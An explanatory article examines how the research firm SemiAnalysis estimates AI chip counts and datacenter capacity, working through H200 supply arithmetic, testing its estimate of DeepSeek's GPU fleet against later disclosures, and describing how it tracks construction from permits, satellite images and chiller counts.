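# How SemiAnalysis estimates GPU counts and datacenter construction, and how its figures have held up

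## SemiAnalysis and its method for counting AI chips

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells estimates of how many AI chips are made, which companies get them, and how much datacenter capacity those companies are building to run them. There are few official figures on any of these. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue but not how many chips each customer bought, and most AI companies do not say how many they have, so anyone who wants a count has to estimate it or buy an estimate. The value of SemiAnalysis' figures depends on how the firm produces them and how close they are to the real numbers when a company or official later discloses those or they leak.

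Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis in 2020. In a mid-2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he described growing up in his parents' motel, moderating online hardware forums from the age of 12 and working for two years at a small firm that analysed financial risk. He wrote about chips anonymously until someone exposed his name during an argument online. After three weeks of silence he began a blog under his own name, with two posts on his 24th birthday, and consulting work followed. By the time of the interview he had 90 staff, many of them engineers and many others from hedge funds. Asked about a rumour that revenue had passed $100 million, he neither confirmed nor denied it. The newsletter now has more than 318,000 subscribers, according to SemiAnalysis. *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, by 董, reported, citing a Bloomberg story, that the firm bought Citrini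 Research, a publisher of stock-market research, in September 2026.

Most people read the newsletter, but SemiAnalysis sells its full chip and datacenter figures separately. In August 2026 it offered institutions fourteen "models", which are large spreadsheets of estimates and forecasts. A newsletter subscription included none of them. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) buy the chip model to see how many chips their rivals are deploying. Chip and packaging suppliers use it to plan capacity, and investors use it to forecast revenue. Government agencies are also clients of the firm, according to its recruitment page. Some of these customers know the true figure for their own company and would notice a bad error in it. The public can't check the figures this way, because it sees only the numbers that Patel and his analysts choose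 to share in articles and interviews.

### What there is to count

An accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common kind; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are others. Production begins at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. It prints dozens of processors on a round silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, then cuts them apart into pieces called dies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its HBM stacks in one unit. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The packaging lines also work on wafers, so the industry measures their capacity in wafers per month.

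A company's fleet, or installed base, is all the accelerators it has in place, which is usually more than it uses in any one training run. Because fleets mix chips of very different strength, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak computing power. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as do the H200, which has more memory but the same peak computing power, and the H20, a version for China with about 15% of that power. A fleet of 10,000 H20s can therefore be counted as 10,000 GPUs or about 1,500 H100-equivalents.

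SemiAnalysis also estimates the critical IT power of each datacenter building in a separate Datacenter Model. Critical IT power is the power, in megawatts or gigawatts, that a datacenter can supply to its computers, leaving out cooling and losses. Because chips need electricity, these estimates give the firm a second line of evidence on where chips can go.

### Two counts of every chip

The chip estimates come from SemiAnalysis's *Accelerator & HBM Model*, an Excel workbook with a dashboard. It provides quarterly figures for 22 chip vendors, more than 85 products and more than 60 buyers, with some data going back to 2021 and forecasts to 2030. The firm counts each product from both ends of the supply chain.

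The supply view starts from orders. SemiAnalysis estimates how many wafers the foundries have started for a given chip, how much packaging capacity its designer has booked, and how much HBM the memory makers plan to build. From these it calculates how many units the factories could produce. For the demand view, it estimates actual shipments by product and quarter, which it says it tracks independently of the capacity estimates. Analysts then reconcile the two views, and the firm treats the gap between them as the first sign of a shortage.

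A gap can have more mundane causes, such as the time production takes. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own chip estimates, assumes in its *Methodology* that a processor wafer leaves the foundry about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. When production is growing, the components made in a given quarter will therefore exceed that quarter's sales even if nothing is wrong. Unsold stock can also cause a gap, and it can be very large, as the H200 case below shows. SemiAnalysis does not say publicly how big the gaps usually are, or which of the two views it revises when they disagree.

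After reconciliation, the firm assigns shipments to buyers and adds them up into fleets. It then calculates each fleet's peak and effective computing power. Peak computing power is the number of chips times the maximum operations per second of each. Effective computing power is the peak times the share of it that real training runs achieve on that type of chip. An error in that share would distort effective computing power but not the chip count.

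The approach has been stable for years. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a paid newsletter article, already used packaging and HBM supply to estimate quarterly production for Nvidia, Google, AMD and others. An earlier edition of SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model* workbook had the same supply and demand views and also covered some 60 customers, but over a shorter span, from 2023 to 2027.

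SemiAnalysis's forecasts for later years rest on different evidence from its counts. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), a second-hand account of the firm's paid model, reports that SemiAnalysis revised the model on November 13, 2026, 11 days after the previous release. Estimates for 2026 hardly changed, but forecast spending for 2028 to 2030 fell by 28% to 41%, mainly because AI companies' revenue was growing more slowly and lenders had become more cautious. If this account is right, the method would explain the pattern, because orders for wafers, packaging and memory show the current year's output fairly well, while the figures for 2029 depend on what buyers will be able to pay.

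### The supply limit, worked through for the H200

SemiAnalysis does not publish its formula, but the inputs it lists (wafers, dies per wafer, yields, HBM stacks per package) fit together in a fairly obvious way. Each unit needs all three components, so the scarcest one sets the limit:

> units = the smallest of
>
> (processor wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per unit),
>
> (packaging wafers × units per wafer × packaging yield),
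>
> (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per unit)

Yield is the share of parts that work. The number of good dies per wafer is the total number that fit on the wafer times the processor yield. Epoch AI also accounts for packaging failures, which waste the processor and memory in the unit. The first and third terms should therefore also be multiplied by the packaging yield, as they are in the example.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold roughly 680,000 H200 chips in the fourth quarter of 2024. What did the factories need to make that many?

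Nvidia gives the area of the processor as 814 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer with a 3-millimetre unusable rim has room for about 60 processors. Epoch AI gives a range of 50% to 85% for processor yields on advanced production lines, and 65% is a reasonable middle value for a die this large. That leaves 39 working processors per wafer. For packaging, the processor and six HBM stacks of 11 by 11 millimetres cover about 1,540 square millimetres, so roughly 27 units fit on a wafer. Epoch AI gives a yield of 95% to 99% for this mature kind of packaging, and the example uses 97%.

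| Component | Inputs for the H200 | Needed for 680,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 60 dies per wafer, 65% good, one die per unit | about 18,000 wafers |
| Packaging | 27 units per wafer, 97% good | about 26,000 wafers |
| HBM | six stacks per unit | about 4.2 million stacks |

With those supplies fixed, if the true processor yield was 55% rather than 65%, the 18,000 wafers would give only 33 good dies each, and output would fall 15%, from 680,000 units to about 576,000. At 75%, there would be enough processors for 786,000 units, but packaging and memory would still limit output to 680,000. If the packaging yield was 87% rather than 97%, output would fall 10%, to about 611,000.

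Outsiders are less sure of the processor yield than this. Across Epoch AI's full range of yield estimates, the same 18,000 wafers could supply between 524,000 and 890,000 units. Yield is hard to estimate partly because Nvidia switches off faulty sections of a processor and sells the rest, so whether a processor counts as "good" depends on what Nvidia will accept. SemiAnalysis includes its own yield estimates in the workbook, and if they are better than the public range, they are a large part of what customers are paying for.

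In practice the processor term has mattered less than the other two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American accelerator designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced processor capacity in 2025, but 87% of its CoWoS capacity and about 90% of the HBM market by value. The scarcest component also changes. Those four designers took nearly all CoWoS output around the turn of 2025, but TSMC then expanded it quickly and HBM became the tighter of the two. SemiAnalysis likewise calls HBM the binding constraint for most of the accelerators it tracks. Other components can also be scarce. 李 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* that Patel, at an industry conference in October 2026, named substrates, the small boards on which the packages sit, among the most serious current constraints. The three-term formula omits substrates, so its count would be too high whenever they were the scarcest part.

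This arithmetic is especially useful for ruling out impossible figures. Industry reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, or at most 120,000 in a quarter. If every one of those wafers had gone to the H200, they would have yielded about 3.1 million units, so a source's claim that four million were sold from one quarter's production could not be correct.

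### Where the inputs come from

TSMC publishes its revenue for each generation of chip but not its packaging capacity, and memory makers say little about HBM volumes. SemiAnalysis fills these gaps with public records and conversations.

The public part of SemiAnalysis's data goes beyond company accounts, and a patient outsider could assemble much of it. For its model of the foundries, the firm combines filings, customs data and "wafers-per-tool" estimates, which analysts use to work out a factory's output from its machines. Its monthly product, ChipBook, has an index of revenue at Taiwanese CoWoS suppliers, another for suppliers of Nvidia server parts, and figures on memory exports.

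In one case, Epoch AI compared the firm's wafer counts with an independent estimate, which it made by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometre generation by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer. SemiAnalysis had estimated shipments of 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000 3-nanometre wafers in the four quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's figures were higher by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%, and it suspects that its fixed price caused the difference. The agreement is good, but it tests only the wafer counts, which are the first step in estimating the number of AI chips. Most 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 were used for products other than AI accelerators, with Apple as the largest user, and Nvidia's main accelerators that year were made on an older generation of production lines.

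Patel held the first of these conversations himself. He told Sequoia Capital that he attends more than 40 conferences a year, from an AI research meeting of 20,000 people to a Japanese chemicals conference of about 300 where hardly anyone spoke English. He said he has to ask people what factories are doing today because it isn't in research papers. This is how he learned about supply relationships that neither company had made public, what a chemical costs, and how much of it a machine uses. The work was slow, and at his first specialist conferences on lithography (the printing of circuits on wafers) he failed to understand 90% of what he heard.

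SemiAnalysis now hires analysts to do this work. In a job advert that was online in November 2026, it sought an analyst, preferably in Taiwan, to build relationships with server manufacturers, component suppliers and distributors. The analyst would also follow the monthly revenue figures that Taiwanese companies publish and work out which manufacturers are assembling which AI servers. In another advert, the firm asks junior analysts to distinguish between announced, contracted, installed and available GPU capacity. The adverts cover the right problems, though they may overstate what the firm does in practice.

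Patel does obtain real information before its owners release it. He told The Information for its April 2026 profile, *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published part of what it planned to present at a conference. But it is easier to learn a product plan early than to learn a quantity. A parts supplier sees its own orders and may not know who will own the server.

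Such information also creates a legal risk, since trading on undisclosed facts about a listed company can be a crime. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* require staff to get approval for every personal trade and restrict trading in hundreds of chip and AI stocks. A qualified supervisory analyst reviews research for institutional investors before it goes out. Newsletter articles, where the public sees the firm's numbers, do not get that review.

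Readers cannot trace figures that come from confidential sources. In *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Dylan Patel said he had seen AI labs sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, and added that he was being "a little bit vague here for a reason". He probably has to be vague to hear about the contracts at all, but outsiders cannot check the figure.

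### Which buyer has the chips

The weakest step is assigning shipments to buyers. SemiAnalysis lists the groups it covers: American and Chinese hyperscalers, enterprises, startups and government AI programmes, and neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. It does not explain how it decides which buyer received a given chip. The closest it comes to disclosing a method is a dataset on server racks, which tracks the racks that manufacturers such as Quanta build and the customers they build them for, such as Meta and Microsoft. This should work well for a company that orders racks by the thousand in its own name, but it would not cover a startup that rents its chips.

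The best-known AI labs rent chips on a huge scale. In the March 2026 interview, Patel said OpenAI was using capacity from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, CoreWeave and Oracle, among others. Anthropic's chips are even harder to count, because Amazon, Google or Microsoft can run Anthropic's models on their own chips, sell the service to their own customers and share the revenue. One analyst may reasonably include those chips in Anthropic's fleet and another leave them out, and the two will publish very different totals. Patel also described H100s whose first rental terms, often one to three years, were running out, so that labs willing to pay more could take them over. When that happens, a lab's computing power grows without any new shipments to track.

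Resale and smuggling create a different problem. When a distributor resells servers to a buyer in another country, the manufacturer's records show only the sale to the distributor. If the resale breaks American export controls, both parties have a strong reason to hide it. Anyone counting these chips has to rely on informants or infer the number from what the final user seems able to do.

Unsold stock can also distort a count based on components. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, more than it had sold in the last quarter of 2024. Nvidia probably meant them for Chinese customers, pending permission to export. Earlier that year, new American restrictions had left it with H20s that it could not sell, and Epoch AI infers from the $1.9 billion write-down that there were 600,000 to 700,000 of them. All these chips had used up wafers, packaging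 and HBM, so an analyst who counted components and assumed that everything had shipped would have placed over a million warehoused accelerators in datacenters. The demand view is meant to catch this kind of error, and it should when the stock is this large.

The physical limits hardly help in estimating how many chips a small buyer has. If SemiAnalysis wrongly assigned 10,000 H200s to one AI lab in the fourth quarter of 2024, the error would be 1.5% of that quarter's H200 sales. This is far less than the uncertainty about yields, so comparing supply with demand would not reveal the mistake. Yet if the lab really had 10,000 accelerators, the mistake would double the estimate of its fleet. The firm's most disputed count, of the GPUs available to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is for a small buyer like this, and export controls on China give everyone involved a reason to stay silent.

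## What SemiAnalysis said about DeepSeek's and other labs' GPU fleets

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and said that V3's training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s and cost less than $6 million. Investors around the world sold technology shares, fearing for Nvidia and the other leaders in AI. SemiAnalysis thought they had misread the cost figure. On January 31, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had "access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs".

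About 10,000 of these were H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same computing power but slower links between chips. Another 10,000 were H100s, which American law had barred from China since October 2022. That leaves 30,000, which would be H20s, a much weaker chip and the only Hopper that Nvidia could then sell to Chinese AI companies. The free part of the article does not give a number for the H20s, and it mentions "orders for many more", so it is unclear how many had arrived.

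DeepSeek also had older chips. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade and bought 10,000 A100s (the generation before Hopper) in 2021, before any export controls. High-Flyer made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023, but according to SemiAnalysis the two still shared their GPUs, which they kept at several sites and used for trading, AI research and running finished models. The A100s bring the total to 60,000 GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million.

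SemiAnalysis "believed" the chip counts, but was "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. If $1.6 billion bought 60,000 chips, the average was about $27,000 each. At that price, $500 million would buy about 19,000 chips, less than a third of the fleet SemiAnalysis described.

Little of the evidence was public. Patel and his co-authors mentioned DeepSeek job adverts that promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs, and referred readers to the paid Accelerator Model for the rest. The supply of chips couldn't confirm or rule out the figure either, because 30,000 H20s would be about 3% of the more than one million they estimated Nvidia had made in nine months.

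The number changed as other people repeated it. Some had already said that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, a claim that Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* attributed to the head of another AI company. SemiAnalysis explicitly rejected that claim, which would have meant DeepSeek had about twice the computing power.

### Why 2,048 GPUs and 50,000 can both be right

The V3 figure describes one training run. DeepSeek reported that it took 2.788 million GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. On 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days. A fleet of 10,000 H800s could do that much work 31 times in a year. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the run comes to $5.6 million, the widely quoted cost.

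The $5.6 million cost leaves out most of a lab's chip use. CSIS's *DeepSeek* notes that it excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run and the computing power needed to serve users afterwards. One of DeepSeek's key innovations, a way of storing less data about each conversation, first appeared in an earlier model, V2. According to SemiAnalysis, it took months to develop and used a lot of GPU time, none of which is included in that figure. SemiAnalysis also said that fleets are larger than any single run because it is hard to gather all the GPUs in one place. It named Elon Musk's xAI as the exception among labs, with its whole fleet at a single site.

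This is good evidence that DeepSeek had more than 2,048 GPUs, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek had 50,000, since a lab with 5,000 could have done the same run.

There is no independent confirmation of the GPU hours either. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which investigates China, obtained documents from Nvidia and quoted one in a letter: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". That sentence comes word for word from the summary of DeepSeek's own technical report. Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train efficiently and may well have known it was true, but the quotation shows only that they repeated it.

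### Luk's objections

Glenn Luk, an investor who writes about the Chinese economy, made the most detailed public critique of the estimate. He found that the totals in SemiAnalysis' cost table left out one column. The firm had put the servers at $1.3 billion, but Luk got $1.6 billion when he added up all the columns. He also objected that the table with the source of the chip counts was behind a paywall, and argued that High-Flyer was too small to have paid for so many chips.

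SemiAnalysis seems to have agreed with Luk's arithmetic. Its article now gives his total of $1.6 billion, with no correction notice in the free part. The change must have come early, because a Tom's Hardware news story about the estimate, *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, already had the higher figure. It is not known whether Luk prompted the change. The mistake was in adding up costs and has no bearing on whether the 50,000 chips existed.

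The funding argument is more serious because it is relevant to that. DeepSeek could instead have got the chips with investors' money, by renting them, or with High-Flyer's trading profits.

Investors' money is easy to rule out, because DeepSeek closed its first outside round, of $7 billion, in June 2026, 17 months after the estimate (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

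Renting can't explain most of the fleet that SemiAnalysis described, though it would have avoided the huge initial payment. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 H100s and H800s would cost about $350 million a year, which a rich hedge fund might manage for a while. But SemiAnalysis itself wrote that DeepSeek mostly ran its own datacenters, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in 2026 that the company had built all its clusters itself. DeepSeek may still have rented some chips abroad.

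That leaves High-Flyer and Liang, who controls both companies. High-Flyer managed about $8 billion, most of which presumably belonged to its clients. On common hedge-fund terms (2% of assets a year and 20% of any gains), a year with a 10% return would bring in $320 million before salaries and tax. Its owners would also earn returns on their own money in the fund, which could be much more in a good year. The spending on record is much smaller than $1.6 billion. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) puts the cost of the cluster of about 10,000 A100s at 1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. CyberScoop, citing a House committee report, wrote that High-Flyer initially invested at least $420 million in DeepSeek.

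However, Sinocism (2026), translating a Chinese article, reported that Liang personally put 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) into the 2026 round. That is nearly twice the $1.6 billion that SemiAnalysis said the servers had cost. It doesn't prove that he had the money in 2024, since he may have borrowed some of it or earned it later, but it makes it hard to argue that he couldn't have afforded the servers. Luk's argument doesn't refute the estimate, but it is a reason to doubt it, particularly because the fund would have had to pay for everything within about four years.

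### What officials, Nvidia and DeepSeek said in 2025

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a report on DeepSeek that gave the estimate official backing but no new evidence. Lawmakers said the company had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, and Claims Journal (2025) noted that they were relying on SemiAnalysis. The committee's statement on the report went further, saying DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". SemiAnalysis had said "around" 60,000, and had described a fleet shared with a hedge fund that used it partly for trading. Readers who saw the number in a congressional document could easily have mistaken it for a US government finding.

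In June 2025 a US official separately told Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. The official said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls and was seeking remote access to chips in datacenters there, but declined to say whether the evasion had worked. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

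If the official was right, this supports the most contentious part of SemiAnalysis's estimate, that a fifth of the Hoppers were H100s. But "large volumes" could mean 2,000 or 20,000, and "access" could include chips that DeepSeek rented abroad. Nvidia had an interest in denying that its banned chips had reached China, and it may not have known where resellers sent them.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that training R1 had used 512 H800s and cost $294,000, CTV News reported. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments with a smaller model. That confirmed part of SemiAnalysis' account, though the least disputed part. The paper did not give the size of DeepSeek's GPU fleet.

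It did undermine one of the firm's inferences. The first R1 paper, in January, omitted how much computing power the training took. Patel and his co-authors had written that DeepSeek left this out deliberately, because the amount would reveal that it had more GPUs than its story suggested. The amount turned out to be 512 chips, a quarter of the number DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek may have left things out, and the $294,000 certainly excludes the cost of V3 and failed experiments. But its silence in January was much weaker evidence of a big fleet than SemiAnalysis had thought.

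### Liang's own figure

The best evidence so far is a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors in May 2026, which leaked that July. According to the full Chinese text on the investment site Gelonghui, Liang said that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards. He said that most had arrived in the previous month or two, that more were on the way, and that the company's total computing power had been rather small the year before. The host later asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details, including the number of cards.

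DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and no audio is public. Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li wrote about it. The strongest support comes from 李 and 温 (2026), reporters at the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, who wrote in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed both the May meeting and the content of the transcript. Other support is circumstantial. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a "four-hour meeting" with investors a month before the leak. Fan and Li's sources also said that DeepSeek paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors, which would be an odd reaction if the transcript were completely invented.

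So the transcript is probably authentic, but it may contain errors, because some sentences are garbled, as if software had transcribed a poor recording. The figure of 20,000 appears twice in the passage on chips, which makes a simple mishearing less likely. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) has the same number, but its reporters worked from the leaked file, so it is not an independent source.

Much of the gap between 20,000 and 50,000 comes from the unit. "H-equivalent" most naturally means a card with the computing power of an H100, and most of the chips in SemiAnalysis' estimate were H20s. Nvidia lists a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and H800 in the 16-bit format common in AI training, compared with 312 trillion for the A100 and 148 trillion for the H20.

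| Chip | SemiAnalysis' estimate | Power relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 |
| **All Hoppers** | **50,000** | | **24,500** |
| A100 | 10,000 | 32% | 3,200 |
| **Hoppers and A100s** | **60,000** | | **27,700** |

The 50,000 Hoppers therefore come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, only 23% more than Liang's figure of 20,000. This assumes he meant peak computing power. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and can read it faster, so it is relatively good at running trained models. If DeepSeek rated its cards by how well they run models, each H20 would count for much more, and the estimate would be much further above Liang's figure.

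Even on the favourable reading, the dates count against SemiAnalysis, because its estimate was for January 2025 and Liang was describing the fleet in May 2026. If most of his 20,000 had arrived in the previous month or two, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in early spring 2026, more than a year after SemiAnalysis credited it with 24,500. The estimate would then have been at least about two and a half times the actual number.

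Three things could narrow the gap. Many of the H20s may have been on order in January 2025 and never delivered, because of the restrictions that left Nvidia with unsold H20s that spring. But the H100s and H800s alone total 20,000, more than double the most that would fit Liang's account. SemiAnalysis also counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and Liang may have left out the hedge fund's share. That would reconcile the figures only if High-Flyer had kept more than half the computing power, which seems a lot for a trading firm whose founder was spending most of his time on DeepSeek. Liang may also have understated the fleet because he was asking for money to buy chips.

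While explaining why the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, he also said that DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" cards. He did not say which cards or how many, but the remark fits the US official's account better than Nvidia's denial. SemiAnalysis may well have been right that DeepSeek had chips it was not supposed to have, and that its fleet was several times larger than the 2,048 GPUs used in the V3 run. But if the transcript is accurate, the estimate of 50,000 was still much too high.

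## How it measures datacenters from permits, satellite images and power filings

DeepSeek could keep its number of GPUs secret, but a large datacenter is hard to hide because it needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph it. SemiAnalysis uses these traces to estimate how much capacity each company has and when it will get more. Its paid dataset on buildings, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, covers more than 5,000 facilities and 200 companies, with figures going back to 2017 and forecasts to 2032. The dataset was much narrower in March 2024, when *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) described a database of about 3,500 datacenters, all in North America, and took regional totals for the rest of the world from another research firm.

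Most of the raw material is public. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that SemiAnalysis also orders satellite images of specific sites on specific days, sends people to look at sites, and asks regulators for paper documents that are not online. SemiAnalysis does not disclose its full method.

### One building, five stages

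Suppose a developer wants to build a 100 MW datacenter on farmland and lease it to a cloud company. SemiAnalysis divides the life of every facility into five stages and uses different evidence for each.

A datacenter project first appears in local records, while the developer is still acquiring land and permits. Property records show the buyer and site boundaries, and zoning applications show the intended use. If the developer plans its own generators, it also needs an air permit, and the application usually lists their number and type. Analysts can add up the generators' output to estimate how big the campus might become. SemiAnalysis' software searches thousands of local-government and utility websites for these documents, some of which are scans of handwritten pages.

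Many projects never get further than this. Large cloud companies buy more sites than they use, and small developers announce projects before they have customers or money. Even a permit can be weak evidence. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) found that a proposed 560 MW power plant in Texas got its standard air permit in under four weeks for a $900 fee (*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). SemiAnalysis generally treats a project as high-risk until the developer has at least two of three things: the land, a definite source of power, and approved permits.

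Once builders break ground, SemiAnalysis can track construction with software that compares successive satellite images and flags levelled earth, foundations and steel. The images show when construction began, though a levelled site may stay empty for months. The developer CloudBurst broke ground in Texas in November 2025 on a 50 MW first phase that it hoped to open by the end of 2026. By June 2026 it had not started building the shell, and Knuhtsen and colleagues judged the opening date too ambitious.

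As the shell goes up and contractors fit it out, the analysts can estimate how much power the building will support by measuring the roof and looking at the chillers (the machines that cool the water or air) and the backup generators. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be sized to match their power use. If the developer of the 100 MW building installs spare chillers in case some fail, the analysts could overestimate its capacity. They could also think the building is nearly finished when it isn't, because the outer walls often take less time than the wiring and cooling.

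A datacenter needs a power supply before it can open. Substations and transformers are visible from above, and utilities file documents about new connections. SemiAnalysis also obtains data on power use through public-records requests. A connection request is weak evidence because developers can ask for far more power than they will ever use. For a site that generates its own electricity, gas contracts are often better evidence than permits. Holbrook and colleagues describe one campus with a pending air permit for 5,230 MW of generators but only enough gas under contract to run about 750 MW of them.

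Finally, the tenant installs its computers, which satellite images can't show. SemiAnalysis compares the power available at this stage with its estimates of chip shipments, so a mistake about which buyer received the chips can carry over into this comparison. The Datacenter Model also divides the megawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic use in each building between training models and running them. Permits and photographs can't show that, and the firm doesn't explain in its description of the model how it makes the split.

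### Predicting the opening date

SemiAnalysis estimates when a building will open by combining two observations:

> opening date = start of construction + the operator's usual building time

Eliahou Ontiveros described this method in a January 2026 interview, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). SemiAnalysis uses it to forecast capacity six quarters ahead.

Building time depends heavily on the design. Meta's old H-shaped datacenters took two to two and a half years. A later rectangular design took 12 to 15 months, and Meta is now aiming for six months with what are essentially large tents. The three designs are easy to tell apart in satellite images. If Meta started a building in January 2026, the formula would give an opening in July 2026 for a tent, early 2027 for the rectangular design and 2028 for the H-shaped one.

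The method should work well for companies that have built the same building many times. A new developer has no usual building time, so the analysts have to use other companies' times or estimate how long each remaining task will take. The formula also assumes that power will be ready when the building is, which it wasn't in New Mexico.

### From megawatts to GPUs

Once the analysts have a figure for critical IT power, they can estimate how many chips it would support:

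> GPUs supported = critical IT power ÷ power drawn per GPU

The power figure for each GPU has to include its share of the other equipment in the racks. Patel and colleagues started with the H100's rating of 700 watts. They added about 575 watts for its share of the server's CPUs, memory and network parts, and another 114 for storage, management servers and the switches that connect the servers. The total is 1,389 watts per GPU, so a cluster of 20,480 H100s needs 28.4 MW. Dividing the same power by 700 watts would nearly double the estimated GPU count.

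SemiAnalysis keeps its current figures for newer chips in the paid model, but a rough estimate of power per GPU is possible for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. The GB200 NVL72, a common Blackwell rack, has 72 GPUs and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, or about 1.67 kilowatts per GPU. Adding 9% for equipment outside the servers, as in the H100 example, gives about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU.

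| Critical IT power | H100s, at 1,389 watts | Blackwell GPUs, at about 1,800 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| 100 MW | 72,000 | 56,000 |
| 1,300 MW | 936,000 | 722,000 |

Readers can easily put the wrong power figure into this formula. SemiAnalysis gives the New Mexico campus 1.3 GW of critical IT power, but news stories usually describe it by the size of its planned power plant, 2.45 GW. The plant also has to run the cooling and presumably needs spare capacity. Dividing its full output by 1.8 kilowatts would give 1.36 million Blackwell GPUs, almost double the number in the table.

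Even with the right figure, the result is an upper limit on the number of chips running, not a count of them. The power may be ready months before the chips arrive, and the tenant may fill one hall at a time or use part of the building for ordinary servers. The limit is also approximate, because Patel and colleagues assumed that equipment uses 80% of its rated power on average. An operator willing to slow its chips at the busiest moments could install more than the formula allows.

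Meter readings track the running hardware more closely, but they require more assumptions. In the same example, the 20,480 H100s run at 80% of their rated power, and cooling and losses add 25%, so the site draws about 28.4 MW from the grid. If the chips were running at 60% instead, the same meter reading would mean about 27,000 GPUs.

### Nebius in New Jersey

The main American campus of Nebius, a neocloud, is in New Jersey and has a planned capacity of 300 MW. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a datacenter in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

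In September an executive on the project was still saying the first 50 MW building was almost ready. SemiAnalysis' pictures from that month showed workers putting chillers on the roof, but only enough for 25 MW. On December 15 the chillers for the other 25 MW were still not in place, so with two weeks of the year left, Nebius had about a quarter of the promised power, enough for around 14,000 Blackwell GPUs instead of 56,000. SemiAnalysis thinks DataOne finished the building in January or February 2026, which was behind DataOne's own schedule but fast for the industry.

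Chiller counts are better evidence that a datacenter isn't ready than that it is. Computers overheat without cooling, so a building with half its chillers can't run at full power, but one with all its chillers may still lack wiring or a power supply. The December picture is therefore good evidence that Nebius had no more than about 25 MW. SemiAnalysis's claim that the first 25 MW was working by October is less certain, because the firm inferred that from the chillers too.

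DataOne publicly admitted a first delay in June 2025, so the project was certainly late. But the figure for delivered megawatts is SemiAnalysis' own estimate, which it published only in June 2026. It may have warned clients much earlier, but outsiders can't check that.

### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

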